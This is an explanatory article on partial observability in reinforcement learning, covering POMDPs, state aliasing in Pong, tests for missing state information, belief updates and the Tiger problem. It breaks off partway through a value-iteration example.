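# Partial observability in reinforcement learning: hidden states, observations and perturbation attacks

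## State, observation and why they differ

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step, the agent receives some information about its environment and chooses an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The state of the environment is the full description that, together with the agent's action, determines the probabilities of what happens next. Agents rarely have access to the state and instead receive an observation, such as a camera frame, a sensor reading or a page of text. When the observation omits part of the state, the problem is partially observable.

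The study of partial observability grew out of control theory. Åström (1965) described the general framework for systems with discrete states in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Operations researchers developed it further and named it the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) then brought the operations researchers' results into artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*.

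### Decisions with the state in view

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that sees the state. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), which give the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The model assumes the Markov property, which means that once the current state and action are known, the past does not help predict the next state and reward. As Kaelbling and colleagues stress, the effects of actions in an MDP can be very uncertain, but the agent always knows its current state.

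A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Policies are judged by their return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, or the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … where a discount factor is given. With γ = 0.99, a point won 100 steps from now counts for only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of a point won now. The discounted return also equals the expected total reward if the game ended after each step with probability 1 − γ, here one in a hundred. In a finite MDP with discounting, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting point. An agent loses this guarantee when it can no longer see the state.

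The video game Pong illustrates the difference. The agent moves a paddle up or down, or leaves it still, and tries to get a ball past the computer's paddle. Scores range from −21 to 21 (*An Approach to Partial Observability in Games*, 2021), so the undiscounted return of a game lies in that range too. The game runs on an Atari 2600, whose 128 bytes of working memory fully describe the state of a game, according to Hausknecht and Stone (*Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, 2015). An agent that read those bytes would therefore be playing an MDP.

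### What one frame of Pong leaves out

Agents that play Atari games usually receive the screen but not the console's memory. A POMDP covers this case by adding a set of possible observations, Ω, and an observation function, O, to the MDP.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Pong |
|---|---|---|
| S | States | Possible contents of the console's memory |
| A | Actions | Paddle up, paddle down, no action |
| T | Transition probabilities | The rules by which ball and paddles move |
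| R | Reward | +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost, otherwise 0 |
| Ω | Possible observations | Screen images of 210 × 160 pixels |
| O | Observation function | The drawing of the screen from the memory |
| γ | Discount factor | For example 0.99 |

O(o | s) is the probability that the agent receives observation o when the state is s. In Pong, each state produces one particular image with probability 1. Kaelbling and colleagues also let O depend on the last action, but including the last action in the state has the same effect. An MDP is the special case in which the observation always identifies the state.

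A single Pong image shows the paddles and the ball but, as Hausknecht and Stone point out, not the ball's velocity. The velocity is missing even though the image's 33,600 pixels in 128 colours amount to 29,400 bytes, about 230 times the size of the memory that holds the state.

Suppose that the ball is approaching the agent's paddle and stands at pixel row 100, that it moves two rows per frame, and that over many games it is as often on its way up as down. From this frame alone, the best prediction is that the ball will next appear at row 98 or row 102, with probability one half each. Now add the previous frame, in which the ball stood at row 98. Barring a bounce, the next row is 102 with certainty. The past has improved the prediction, so the frame does not have the Markov property, although the game does. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement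 Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, write the general condition as

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, aₜ) ≠ Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, aₜ, …, o₀, a₀).

The two states behind the frame, ball rising and ball falling, call for different paddle movements and produce the same observation. This is state aliasing, and to the agent it looks like randomness. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a benchmark of deliberately disturbed Atari games, separate the two with a standard identity for the variance:

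Var[s′ | o, a] = E[Var(s′ | s, a)] + Var(E[s′ | s, a]),

where the outer average and the outer variance run over the states that could lie behind o. The average on the right is the environment's own randomness, and the variance of the expectations is the part that aliasing adds. For the ball's next row the total variance is 4, of which the game's own randomness contributes 0 and aliasing all 4. A longer look at the screen removes every bit of it, whereas no amount of looking would predict a fair die.

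### Why the state is out of reach

Barsainyan and colleagues distinguish observations that lack state variables from those that contain the information but make it hard to extract. An observation of the second kind removes nearly all of the uncertainty about the state, while one of the first kind removes far less. A better image network can fix poor extraction, but no network can recover a variable from a frame that lacks it. They class the standard Atari screen as an extraction problem because they say it contains all the game's information. However, a single frame of Pong does not show velocity, so by their own definition it lacks a state variable. Only a stack of several frames fits their classification.

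Often a state variable is hidden because no sensor measures it. In the machine-maintenance example in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, the controller cannot see the machine's internal condition and must rely on outputs that depend on it only probabilistically. In other cases a sensor exists but is noisy. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building to which a corridor sometimes looks like a corner, so the relation between states and observations is many-to-many.

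Occlusion hides part of an observation and leaves the rest intact. *An Approach to Partial Observability in Games* masks two thirds of the Pong screen and lets the model choose which third to look at. Barsainyan and colleagues hid most of the right half of the screen in the game Boxing, and their agents learned to keep the opponent in the visible part. Agents can therefore influence what they observe, and a good policy under partial observability sometimes takes an action to get a better view.

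An observation can also be complete and accurate but arrive too late, as when someone steers a vehicle over a slow radio link. *Markov Decision Processes with State-Information Lag* treats the case in which the physical state becomes known one step late. This case is unusually simple to handle, because the previous state and the action taken since then together have the Markov property, so the methods for MDPs apply. The return is still lower than it would be with up-to-date information, and the difference is how much could be gained by removing the delay.

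An agent cannot directly observe other agents' intentions. Pong's built-in opponent follows a fixed program, so its behavior is part of T, but if a person plays instead, where she means to send the ball is a hidden variable. Other worlds are too large for the agent to receive in full. In the maze tasks in Tao and colleagues' benchmark, the agent sees only the 3 × 2 patch of cells in front of it and has to work out both its own location and the goal's. These causes often occur together. In another of their tasks, a single camera image of a simulated walking robot does not show the speed of any joint or the parts of the body that are behind others.

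A missing variable does not always matter, though. When Barsainyan and colleagues hid the score and the clock in Boxing, the average return of DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, rose from 84.2 to 86.9. The gain may be due to chance, since each setting had three training runs, but there is no sign that the agent needed either display.

### Why the history matters

In the earlier example of the ball at row 100, suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for moving the paddle in the correct direction and 0 otherwise. A memoryless policy, which uses only the current observation, has to treat both states alike, so it gets 0.5 on average, the same as choosing by coin toss. A policy that remembers the previous frame gets 1.

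Kaelbling and colleagues describe the same failure in their office building example, where a memoryless robot would perform the same action in every place that looks the same. They add that randomness helps such a robot over a longer task, because a fixed rule can trap it in a loop that a random move would break. They consider memory necessary for truly effective behaviour.

How far back an agent must remember depends on the environment. Two frames are enough to show which way a ball is moving, but an agent in a maze may need something it saw 200 steps ago. The history, the sequence of observations and actions up to the present step, is always enough because it contains everything the agent has received. It includes actions because they affect how observations should be interpreted. If a robot sees the same corridor view twice, for example, its actions help it tell whether it stayed in place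 or moved to a similar-looking spot.

The Deep Q-Network (DQN) in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) learned seven Atari games from pixels. Many emulator states look the same on a single screen, so the paper formally treats each complete sequence of screens and actions as a distinct state. This makes the game an MDP, which is finite as long as every game ends but has an enormous number of states. With three actions and only ten distinguishable images, there are 10⁵ × 3⁴, or 8.1 million, possible histories by the fifth observation, too many for any agent to visit each one often enough to learn what to do there.

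Practical agents therefore compress the history, either into a belief (a probability distribution over states given the history) or into a learned or hand-made memory. DQN kept the last four frames. Hausknecht and Stone considered 49 Atari games and could not identify one that was still partially observable with four frames as input. That does not prove that none exists, and Tao and colleagues write more cautiously that four frames are "usually assumed" to be enough.

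### Calling the observation "the state"

Much of the literature uses "state" to mean an observation. OpenAI's introductory *Key Concepts in RL* defines the two terms separately, then warns that the notation sometimes has s where o would be correct. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still describes DQN as learning from "the visual state, the raw pixels". Even Hausknecht and Stone, whose subject is the difference between state and observation, describe DQN's input as the last four states the agent has encountered.

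Readers can usually tell when "state" means an observation, but using the word this way assumes, without checking, that the observation has the Markov property. Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and the theory behind them relies on that property. Hausknecht and Stone point out that the estimate can be arbitrarily bad if the observations are not Markov.

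Treating observations as the state also obscures what counts as harm. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, argue that safety makes sense only with respect to the true state. A car that has hit something has crashed, whatever its camera shows. If the pixels were the state, changing a pixel would change the world, so there would be no way to describe an attacker who changes only the image.

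### Noise and perturbation

A perturbation changes the observation but not the state of the environment. In the formulation of Wu and colleagues, the agent receives o′ = o + δ instead of o, where the size of δ is at most ε. If size means the largest change to any one entry, no pixel value changes by more than ε. A gust of wind that deflects a ball and a fault that replaces the agent's chosen action with another are not perturbations, because they change what happens rather than what the agent sees.

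Ordinary noise also changes the observation, but its probabilities are fixed as part of O, so an agent that knows or learns them can allow for them. An attacker chooses the change, and may base that choice on the true state and the agent's policy.

Errors chosen by an attacker can do far more harm than the same number of random errors. Suppose that a sensor reports whether the ball is rising or falling, that one step in twenty decides whether the paddle meets the ball, and that the agent follows the majority of its last three readings. If each reading is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others, then on average two readings in twenty are false. The majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so the agent errs at about one decisive step in 36. If an attacker instead falsifies two of the last three readings before each decisive step and leaves the rest alone,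 two readings in twenty are still false, but the agent errs at every decisive step.

If an attacker followed a fixed and known rule, that rule would be another observation function, and the agent could plan around it as it plans around noise. The attacker is dangerous because he can choose the rule after studying the policy, and the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) includes this ability in its model.

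When building or evaluating an agent, it therefore helps to test first whether the observation omits information the task requires. If it does, the next step is to supply that information through a belief state or memory. Adversarial perturbations are best studied after that, because when an agent already fails on unperturbed observations, it is hard to tell how much harm an attack adds.

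## Testing whether an observation leaves out something the agent needs

Missing information does not always matter, but being unable to tell just two states apart can be enough to make an agent fail. Anyone building an agent therefore needs to know whether a particular piece of missing information lowers the return, and by how much.

### What aliasing costs

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) uses an environment with two states, two actions and a single observation, so the agent never sees which state it is in. Action A earns 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and action B does the reverse. The agent switches states when it earns 1 and stays where it is when it earns −1. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a coin toss decides the starting state.

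An agent that sees the state takes the rewarding action every time and collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A deterministic memoryless policy has only one observation to respond to, so it always takes the same action. If that action is A, an agent that starts in the first state earns 1 and then −1 forever, a return of 1 − 9 = −8. If it starts in the second state, it earns −1 forever, a return of −10. The average is −9, and always taking B gives the same average. An agent that flips a coin at every step is right half the time and has an expected return of 0.

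An agent can recover nearly all of the return by remembering only its last action. Action A always leaves the agent in the second state, whether it moved there or stayed there, and B always leaves it in the first. The last action therefore identifies the current state, so the agent can alternate between A and B. It can go wrong only on its first step, so its return is 10 if it guesses correctly and −1 + 9 = 8 if it doesn't, or 9 on average.

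No memoryless policy does better here than the coin flip. After the first step, the agent earns 1 when it switches actions and −1 when it repeats the previous one. If it chooses A with probability p, its average reward per step is −(2p − 1)², and its expected total return is −9(2p − 1)². This is 0 when p = ½ and falls to −9 when p is 0 or 1. A random memoryless policy can therefore beat every deterministic memoryless policy, whereas in a finite discounted MDP some deterministic policy is always optimal. Singh and colleagues compare this to game theory, where the best strategy in a zero-sum game may be random because the opponent's move is hidden. Randomness also matters when an attacker chooses the observation.

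The loss has no upper limit, because it grows in proportion to the rewards. If the rewards were 100 and −100, the gap between seeing the state and always taking the same action would grow from 19 to 1,900. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect standard algorithms to get only slightly worse when observations are only slightly non-Markov.

With aliasing, there may also be no memoryless policy that is best from every starting point. Singh and colleagues give a four-state example in which two states share an observation. Making one action more likely in those two states raises the value of one earlier observation and lowers the value of another. The ranking of policies then depends on how often the agent meets each situation, so they recommend judging policies by average reward per step. Comparisons of returns should likewise use the same mix of starting states.

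*Learning Policies with External Memory* notes, however, that memoryless policies perform fairly well in many partially observable environments, although finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, describe methods that estimate the state from memory as "notoriously expensive". It is therefore worth testing whether an agent needs memory before adding it.

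### Comparing returns with more and less information

The most direct test is to give the agent the missing information and see whether its return rises. Tao and colleagues call an environment memory improvable if agents with more state information outperform agents with less, other factors being roughly equal. Their benchmark, POBAX (Partially Observable Benchmarks in JAX, after the software library it uses), consists of environments with this property. The comparison goes as follows:

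1. Train a memoryless agent on the observation. Its return is the floor.
2. Train an agent with memory on the same observation, for example one with a recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers from step to step.
3. Train an agent on the full state, or on as much of it as the simulator can supply. Its return is the ceiling.
4. Keep the learning algorithm, network size and amount of experience the same for all three, tune each agent's learning rate separately, and repeat the runs with enough random seeds to tell a gap from chance.

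Tao and colleagues tuned their agents on a few seeds, then ran the chosen settings on 30 seeds. Separate tuning is important because the best learning rate can differ between agents. In T-Maze, a corridor task in which the agent must remember a signal from the first square, the recurrent agent's best rate was ten times the memoryless agent's, so a shared rate would have handicapped one of them.

In the two-state example, the floor is 0, the agent with memory scores 9 and the ceiling is 10. The missing information is therefore worth 10 points, and memory recovers 9 of them. The agent can't get the last point because nothing in its history reveals the starting state before its first action.

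The game Battleship shows how much the choice of ceiling matters. Tao and colleagues describe three versions of it:

- The agent learns only whether its last shot hit.
- The agent sees a grid of all its hits and misses so far. They call this "perfect memory", and it has the Markov property because earlier observations would add nothing.
- The agent also sees where the ships are.

In the benchmark, four ships cover 14 of the 100 squares, and the agent loses 1 point per shot and gains 100 for sinking the last ship. An agent that sees the ships needs 14 shots and scores 86. One that fires at random squares, never the same one twice, needs about 94 shots on average and scores about 6. Memory can close part of that 80-point gap, because a record of hits and misses narrows down where the remaining ships can lie, but the agent still has to find each ship by guessing. A fair target for an agent with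 memory is therefore the average score of a program that plays optimally from its belief about the ships, which Tao and colleagues used as their ceiling. Their game also blocks repeated shots, so every agent avoids them, even one without memory.

The full state may be unavailable on a physical robot or a live website, but researchers can still remove something from the observation and see whether the return falls. Tao and colleagues did this with Crafter, a survival game that is already partially observable, by cropping the player's inventory out of the image. They used the return of an agent that still saw its inventory as the upper reference point.

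### Where to look for missing information

To choose what to supply in such a comparison, a builder needs some idea of what might be missing. Tao and colleagues list eight common categories of partial observability. They do not claim the list is complete, and one environment can belong to several.

| Category | What the agent does not know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy state features | The true value behind a noisy reading | Balancing a pole with noisy sensors |
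| Visual occlusion | What lies behind something or too far away | A walking robot seen through a camera |
| Object uncertainty and tracking | The condition or position of objects | RockSample, in which a rover tests rocks to find the good ones |
| Spatial uncertainty | Its own location or the layout | A maze seen from inside |
| Moment features | Positions or velocities | A robot that senses only the speed of its joints |
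| Unknown opposition | The policies of other agents | Games with several players |
| Episode nonstationarity | What has changed since the last episode | A maze with a new start and goal each time |
| Needle in a haystack | A random sequence shown once | Repeating a shuffled deck of 52 cards backwards |

The environments in POBAX cover five of the eight kinds of partial observability. Tao and colleagues leave opponents to other benchmarks, so a good result on POBAX is not evidence that an agent can cope with an unfamiliar opponent. They exclude the card task because it tests only the length of an agent's memory. They also doubt that added noise is a useful test, since agents without memory already balance the pole well when their observations are noisy.

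### When less information gives a higher return

An agent with partial observations can also outperform one that sees the full state. In a popular set of tests, researchers hide either the positions or the velocities of a simulated robot's joints. Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents with this masked input beat memoryless agents with the full state more often than not, for example on the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker when the recurrent agents received only positions. The missing information cannot have helped, but the agents also had different networks, and on these tasks that difference mattered more than the difference in inputs.

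When a recurrent agent outperforms a memoryless one, the advantage may come from the network itself as well as from using memory to recover the hidden velocities. Training both agents on the full state helps to separate the two effects. If the recurrent agent still does better, at least part of its advantage comes from the network. For RockSample and two velocity-only robots, Tao and colleagues gave the ceiling agent a recurrent network because it performed better with one even when its input was complete.

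Tao and colleagues examined two other confounders, network width (the number of units in each hidden layer) and the number of copies of the environment that run in parallel during training. On the velocity-only Walker, returns improved as the width rose from 32 to 64 to 256, with smaller gains each time. In one maze, agents generally did better with 256 copies than with 64, although the total experience was the same. More copies mean larger batches and fewer updates, so a setting that seems to affect only computing speed also affects what the agent learns. The researchers used five seeds in both experiments and did not study other likely confounders, such as how the input is encoded.

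These factors can also hide a real benefit from memory. Results from POPGym, a 2023 benchmark, implied that memory does not help in Battleship, but it does in POBAX. Tao and colleagues attribute such disagreements to small differences in testing and tuning, and say that many earlier benchmarks kept the default settings.

Finding no gap between the agents is therefore only weak evidence that the observation leaves out nothing the agent needs. All the agents may have failed for another reason. Tao and colleagues left out their third and largest maze because its rewards are so rare that all three memory algorithms they tried failed at exploration. Averages can also hide rare events. If a hidden warning matters in one episode out of 10,000 and missing it lowers that episode's return by 100 points, the average return changes by 0.01, which is too small to detect with any practical number of runs.

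### Predicting the next observation and reward

Another test checks the Markov property directly by measuring whether the past improves predictions. It needs only recorded experience, so it also works when the full state is unavailable.

The tester trains one model to predict the next observation and reward from the current observation and action, and a second model that also receives earlier observations and actions. The tester then compares the two models on held-out data. In the earlier Pong example, adding the previous frame cuts the mean squared error for the ball's next row from 4 to 0.

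Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, turns this idea into a score between 0 and 1. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two linear models then try to predict the forest's errors, one from the current step alone and the other from the last three steps. The score is the fraction by which the extra steps reduce the error:

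score = (error without history − error with history) / error without history,

with negative values set to 0. For the Pong ball the score would be 1. An earlier version, in *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), used partial correlations, which capture only linear relationships. That paper also points out why such a score might be useful: a poor final return does not tell the tester whether the observations are to blame.

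The evidence for the newer score is mixed. Mysore added noise to the observations in six simulated control tasks, with each step's noise equal to α times the previous step's noise plus a fresh random amount. A larger α makes the noise more predictable from the past, so the score should rise. The score rose reliably in 7 of 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm, mostly in walking tasks with many sensor readings, and fell in 8. Mysore attributes the falls to the random forest, which in tasks with few readings picks up the signal that the linear models are supposed to find.

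The score stayed near zero for untrained, randomly acting policies under the same noise. Mysore takes this as a sign that the score does not raise false alarms, but the noise made those observations non-Markov too, so the low score looks more like a missed detection. A high score can still be useful. When Mysore made the pole-balancing task CartPole partially observable, the score detected the problem, and switching to a policy that used the history recovered all of the lost return.

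The two-state example shows that a prediction test needs to predict rewards as well as observations. Because there is only one observation, the next one is always perfectly predictable, and a test that ignores rewards finds nothing. In data from an agent that chooses actions by coin flip, the current action alone does not help predict the reward, but the current and previous actions together determine it exactly. A linear model would miss this because only the combination of the two actions is informative. A test can also fail by using too little history. With three steps of history, a model cannot connect a signal at the start of a ten-square corridor with the reward at the end.

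The data must also contain enough variety. The alternating agent uses its memory to take A only in the first state and B only in the second. Every action in its records after the first step therefore earns 1, so history seems useless even though the agent needs it to choose the right action.

*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) presents a formal statistical test of the Markov property, which holds when the present observation and action contain all the information the past has about the future. The test assumes that the actions come from a fixed policy that uses only the current observation, and that the process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not drift over time. One model predicts the next observation from the present observation and action, and another predicts the previous observation and action from the present ones. If the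 Markov property holds, the errors of the two models are unrelated. The test multiplies the errors together and rejects the property if the average product is too far from zero. It uses sines and cosines of the data, so it can also detect nonlinear relationships.

A tester can use this procedure to decide how much history to give the agent. Shi and colleagues first apply it to single observations. If the test rejects the Markov property, they repeat it with two consecutive observations joined together, then three, until it no longer rejects the property. In Pong, this should stop at two frames if nothing else is hidden. On simulated and mobile-health data, policies trained on the resulting input had the highest value in almost all cases. If the test rejects the property no matter how many observations they join, they suggest treating the problem as a POMDP. Failing to reject the property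 does not prove that it holds, since there may be too little data to reveal a violation.

### Comparing two estimates of value

The lambda-discrepancy also works from experience alone, but it measures errors in predicted return. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of estimating an observation's value, the return the agent can expect after it under a fixed policy. Monte Carlo estimation averages the returns that followed each visit to the observation. One-step temporal difference (TD) learning adds the reward from a single step to the discounted estimate for the next observation, and repeats this until the estimates settle.

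In an MDP, both methods arrive at the same values because what happens after the next state does not depend on how the agent reached it. If the observation hides something, what happens afterward may depend on how the agent got there, and one-step TD misses this dependence. Singh and colleagues showed in 1994 that TD can give two observations the same value when only one of them reliably leads to a reward.

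In T-Maze, Monte Carlo and one-step TD give different values for the same observation. The first square is blue if the reward lies up at the far junction and red if it lies down, with equal probability. The corridor squares all look alike, and the junction looks the same wherever the reward is. The correct turn earns 4 and the wrong one −0.1. Suppose an agent always walks to the junction and turns up, with no discounting. Every episode that starts on blue ends with 4 and every episode that starts on red ends with −0.1, so Monte Carlo gives the two squares those values. One-step TD first learns the junction's average value, (4 − 0.1)/2 = 1.95, and passes it back along the corridor, so both blue and red get 1.95. The two estimates therefore differ by 2.05 on each starting square.

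The parameter λ blends the two methods. TD(λ) uses returns that follow the actual rewards for n steps and then add an estimate for the rest, and it gives the n-step return a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. At λ = 0 this is one-step TD, and at λ = 1 it is Monte Carlo. The lambda-discrepancy is the size of the difference between the estimates for two values of λ:

Λ = ‖Q^λ₁ − Q^λ₂‖,

where Q gives a value for each pair of observation and action. In practice the tester fixes a policy, collects episodes, computes both sets of estimates and takes the root mean square of their differences over all the pairs visited.

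This average can make a serious problem look small. If the corridor has five squares, an episode has seven steps and only the first shows a difference, so Λ = 2.05/√7, or about 0.77. With 98 corridor squares, Λ would be about 0.2, although forgetting the colour does just as much harm. Checking the largest difference as well as the average avoids this.

Allen and colleagues prove that Λ is zero in every MDP. They also prove that if any memoryless policy gives a nonzero Λ, almost all do. This is because Λ varies smoothly enough with the policy's probabilities that it must be zero either everywhere or almost nowhere.

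The two-state example contains one of the rare exceptions. If the agent chooses A and B with equal probability, perhaps the most natural way to collect test data, both states have a value of 0, so every estimate is 0 and so is Λ. Only this choice of probabilities hides the problem. If the agent instead chooses A with probability ¾, then over a long run Monte Carlo gives action B a value of about −1.1 and one-step TD gives it −1.75. Allen and colleagues avoid such cases in their small environments by drawing 100 random policies and using the one with the largest discrepancy.

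### When the estimates agree without an MDP

Agreement between the two methods is sometimes harmless, because memory would not help. Suppose the first square of T-Maze were white wherever the reward lay. Nothing in the history would then reveal the correct turn, and it would make no difference to the agent if the environment tossed a coin at the junction to place the reward. Both methods would give 1.95 everywhere. An agent that saw the full state would still earn 4 every time, so comparing returns with that agent's would show a gap that memory could not close. Allen and colleagues prove a related result, that a POMDP is equivalent to an MDP if its transitions always lead to the aliased states in fixed proportions.

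The two methods can also agree when the agent needs memory. In Parity Check, an environment built by Allen and colleagues, the agent sees red or blue, then pink or cyan, and then a white junction. The correct turn is up after red and pink or after blue and cyan, and down after the other two pairs. All four pairs are equally likely, so knowing only one colour doesn't help the agent choose. If a correct turn earns 1 and a wrong turn earns −1, every observation has an expected return of 0 under every memoryless policy. Both methods therefore give a value of 0 and Λ is zero, even though an agent that remembered both colours would always be right.

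Adding a small memory before testing exposes the problem. Suppose one bit records the first colour and the agent goes up with probability ¾. After red and then pink, going up is right, so Monte Carlo gives an expected return of ¾ − ¼ = ½. One-step TD gives 0 because it uses the estimated value of the white junction with the bit set to red, which the agent reaches equally often from pink and cyan. Allen and colleagues found that almost any randomly generated one-bit memory reveals a discrepancy in Parity Check, whereas in a true MDP adding memory should leave Λ at zero. Small changes to the environment, such as unequal starting probabilities, also broke the symmetry, which suggests that such symmetric cases are rare.

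Estimation error can also make a complete observation look incomplete. The proofs apply to converged values, but a neural network in training gives only approximations, and two networks can disagree because one has learned faster. A small nonzero Λ from learned values is therefore not enough to show that something is missing.

### Information that is hidden but irrelevant

Prediction tests can also detect information that the agent has no use for. Suppose a camera image includes a status light that repeats the pattern on, on, off, off. The light's next setting is equally likely to be on or off given one frame, but certain given two. A prediction test correctly shows that the observation is not Markov, but if the light is irrelevant to the task, remembering it will not raise the return. The light does not affect the lambda-discrepancy if the policy ignores it. However, a randomly generated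 policy may act differently when the light is on, and then the light affects the rewards and can produce a discrepancy.

Hidden information can affect the return without affecting what the agent should do. Imagine a version of T-Maze in which the reward is always up, and the colour of the first square shows whether it is worth 1 or 2. For an agent that always goes up, Monte Carlo gives the two colours values of 1 and 2, while one-step TD gives both 1.5. The history also improves predictions of the reward. Both tests therefore detect a violation, although the best action is the same for either colour. Only comparing the returns of agents with and without memory would show that the agent doesn't need memory here, because the returns would be equal.

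## Tracking the hidden state when the model is known

If the builder knows the transition probabilities T and the observation function O, the agent can compress its history into a belief b, where b(s) is the probability that the environment is in state s.

### Predicting, then correcting

Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. It first works out where the action is likely to have led, without using o:

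b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s).

It then corrects this prediction with Bayes' rule, which weights each state by how likely that state was to produce o:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) b̄(s′) / Pr(o | b, a).

The divisor is the sum of O(o | s′) b̄(s′) over all states s′. It is the probability the agent assigned to o before receiving it, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1. Engineers call the whole procedure a Bayes filter.

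Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a row of four cells. The agent can recognise the third cell, which is the goal, but the other three look alike. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three non-goal cells. It moves east twice and does not see the goal either time.

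| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Goal | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Predict: east | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Correct: no goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Predict: east | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| Correct: no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The agent is now 74% sure that it is in the last cell, although it has seen nothing that distinguishes that cell from the first two.

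### Why the belief can replace the history

The update uses only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation, so the agent can forget everything earlier without losing anything. For any action a, the belief determines the probability of each next observation and the expected reward, Σₛ b(s)R(s, a). Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give the same probabilities for everything that can follow, whatever the agent does next. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. If rewards reveal something about the state, as in the earlier two-state example, they must be included in the observation.

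Beliefs thus have the Markov property, so a POMDP can be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs. Taking action a in belief b leads to the updated belief for observation o with probability Pr(o | b, a). Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that the agent appears to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state. If the model is correct, however, the belief matches the true probabilities, and an optimal policy for the belief MDP is also optimal for the original problem. The belief MDP is hard to solve because even two hidden states give infinitely many possible beliefs.

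### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues' best-known example has two states. A tiger is behind the left door or the right door with equal probability, and a reward is behind the other. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again.

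Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. In the correction step, each growl from one side multiplies the odds that the tiger is there by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Growls from opposite sides cancel, so the belief depends only on how many more growls have come from one side than from the other.

| Lead in growls | Belief that the tiger is on that side | Expected reward for opening the other door |
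|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

After one growl from the left, for example, opening the right door earns 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. After two, the belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.970. The most likely state is the same in both cases, so an agent that tracked only that state could not tell that opening the right door is a good idea after two growls but not after one.

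An agent that could see the tiger would never listen. Listening doesn't change the doors or the tiger, and it gives a reward of −1. It helps because the agent can use what it hears to choose its next action. Suppose the game ends when a door opens and there is no discounting. Opening a door straight away earns −45 on average. Listening once and then opening the door that seems safer earns −7.5. Waiting until one door has two more growls than the other takes about 2.7 growls on average and earns 4.0. Waiting for a lead of three takes 4.2 growls and earns 5.2. Waiting for a lead of four earns only 4.2 because it takes too long.

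If the game continues after the agent opens a door, listening also delays the next reward. Kaelbling and colleagues found that in this repeating game with discounted rewards, the agent should open a door as soon as it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. In their model, the value of listening is calculated in the same way as the value of opening a door.

### Value functions made of straight lines

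To plan t steps ahead, the agent needs a first action and then, for each observation it might receive, a plan for the remaining t − 1 steps. Kaelbling and colleagues call this a policy tree. If tree p starts with action a and continues with subtree pₒ after observation o, its value in state s is

V_p(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Σₒ O(o | s′) V_pₒ(s′).

An agent with belief b does not know s, so it values tree p at the weighted average Σₛ b(s)V_p(s). The values V_p(s) are fixed, so this average is linear in b, and the tree can be stored as a vector with one value per state. With finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many trees of depth t, and the optimal value V_t(b) is the largest of their values at b. As the maximum of finitely many linear functions, V_t is piecewise linear and convex. In the Tiger problem, the graph of V_t against the probability that the tiger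 is on the left is a valley of straight segments, lowest where the agent is least sure.

Convexity also explains why information never lowers the agent's expected reward if getting it carries no penalty. The beliefs the agent might hold after listening average to the belief it held before, and a convex curve's average height at several points is at least its height at the average of those points. Listening is worthwhile when the gain in expected reward exceeds its penalty.

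Value iteration builds these vectors backwards from the last step. With one step left in the Tiger problem there are three trees, one for each action. Written as the value if the tiger is on the left followed by the value if it is on the right, their vectors are (−1, −1) for listening, (10, −100) for opening the right door and (−100, 10) for opening the left. Now add a step, without discounting. One possible tree is to listen, then open the right door if the growl comes from the left and listen again if it comes from the right. Its two values are

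−1 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−1) = 7.35

−1 + 0.15 × (−100) + 0.85 × (−1) = −16.85.

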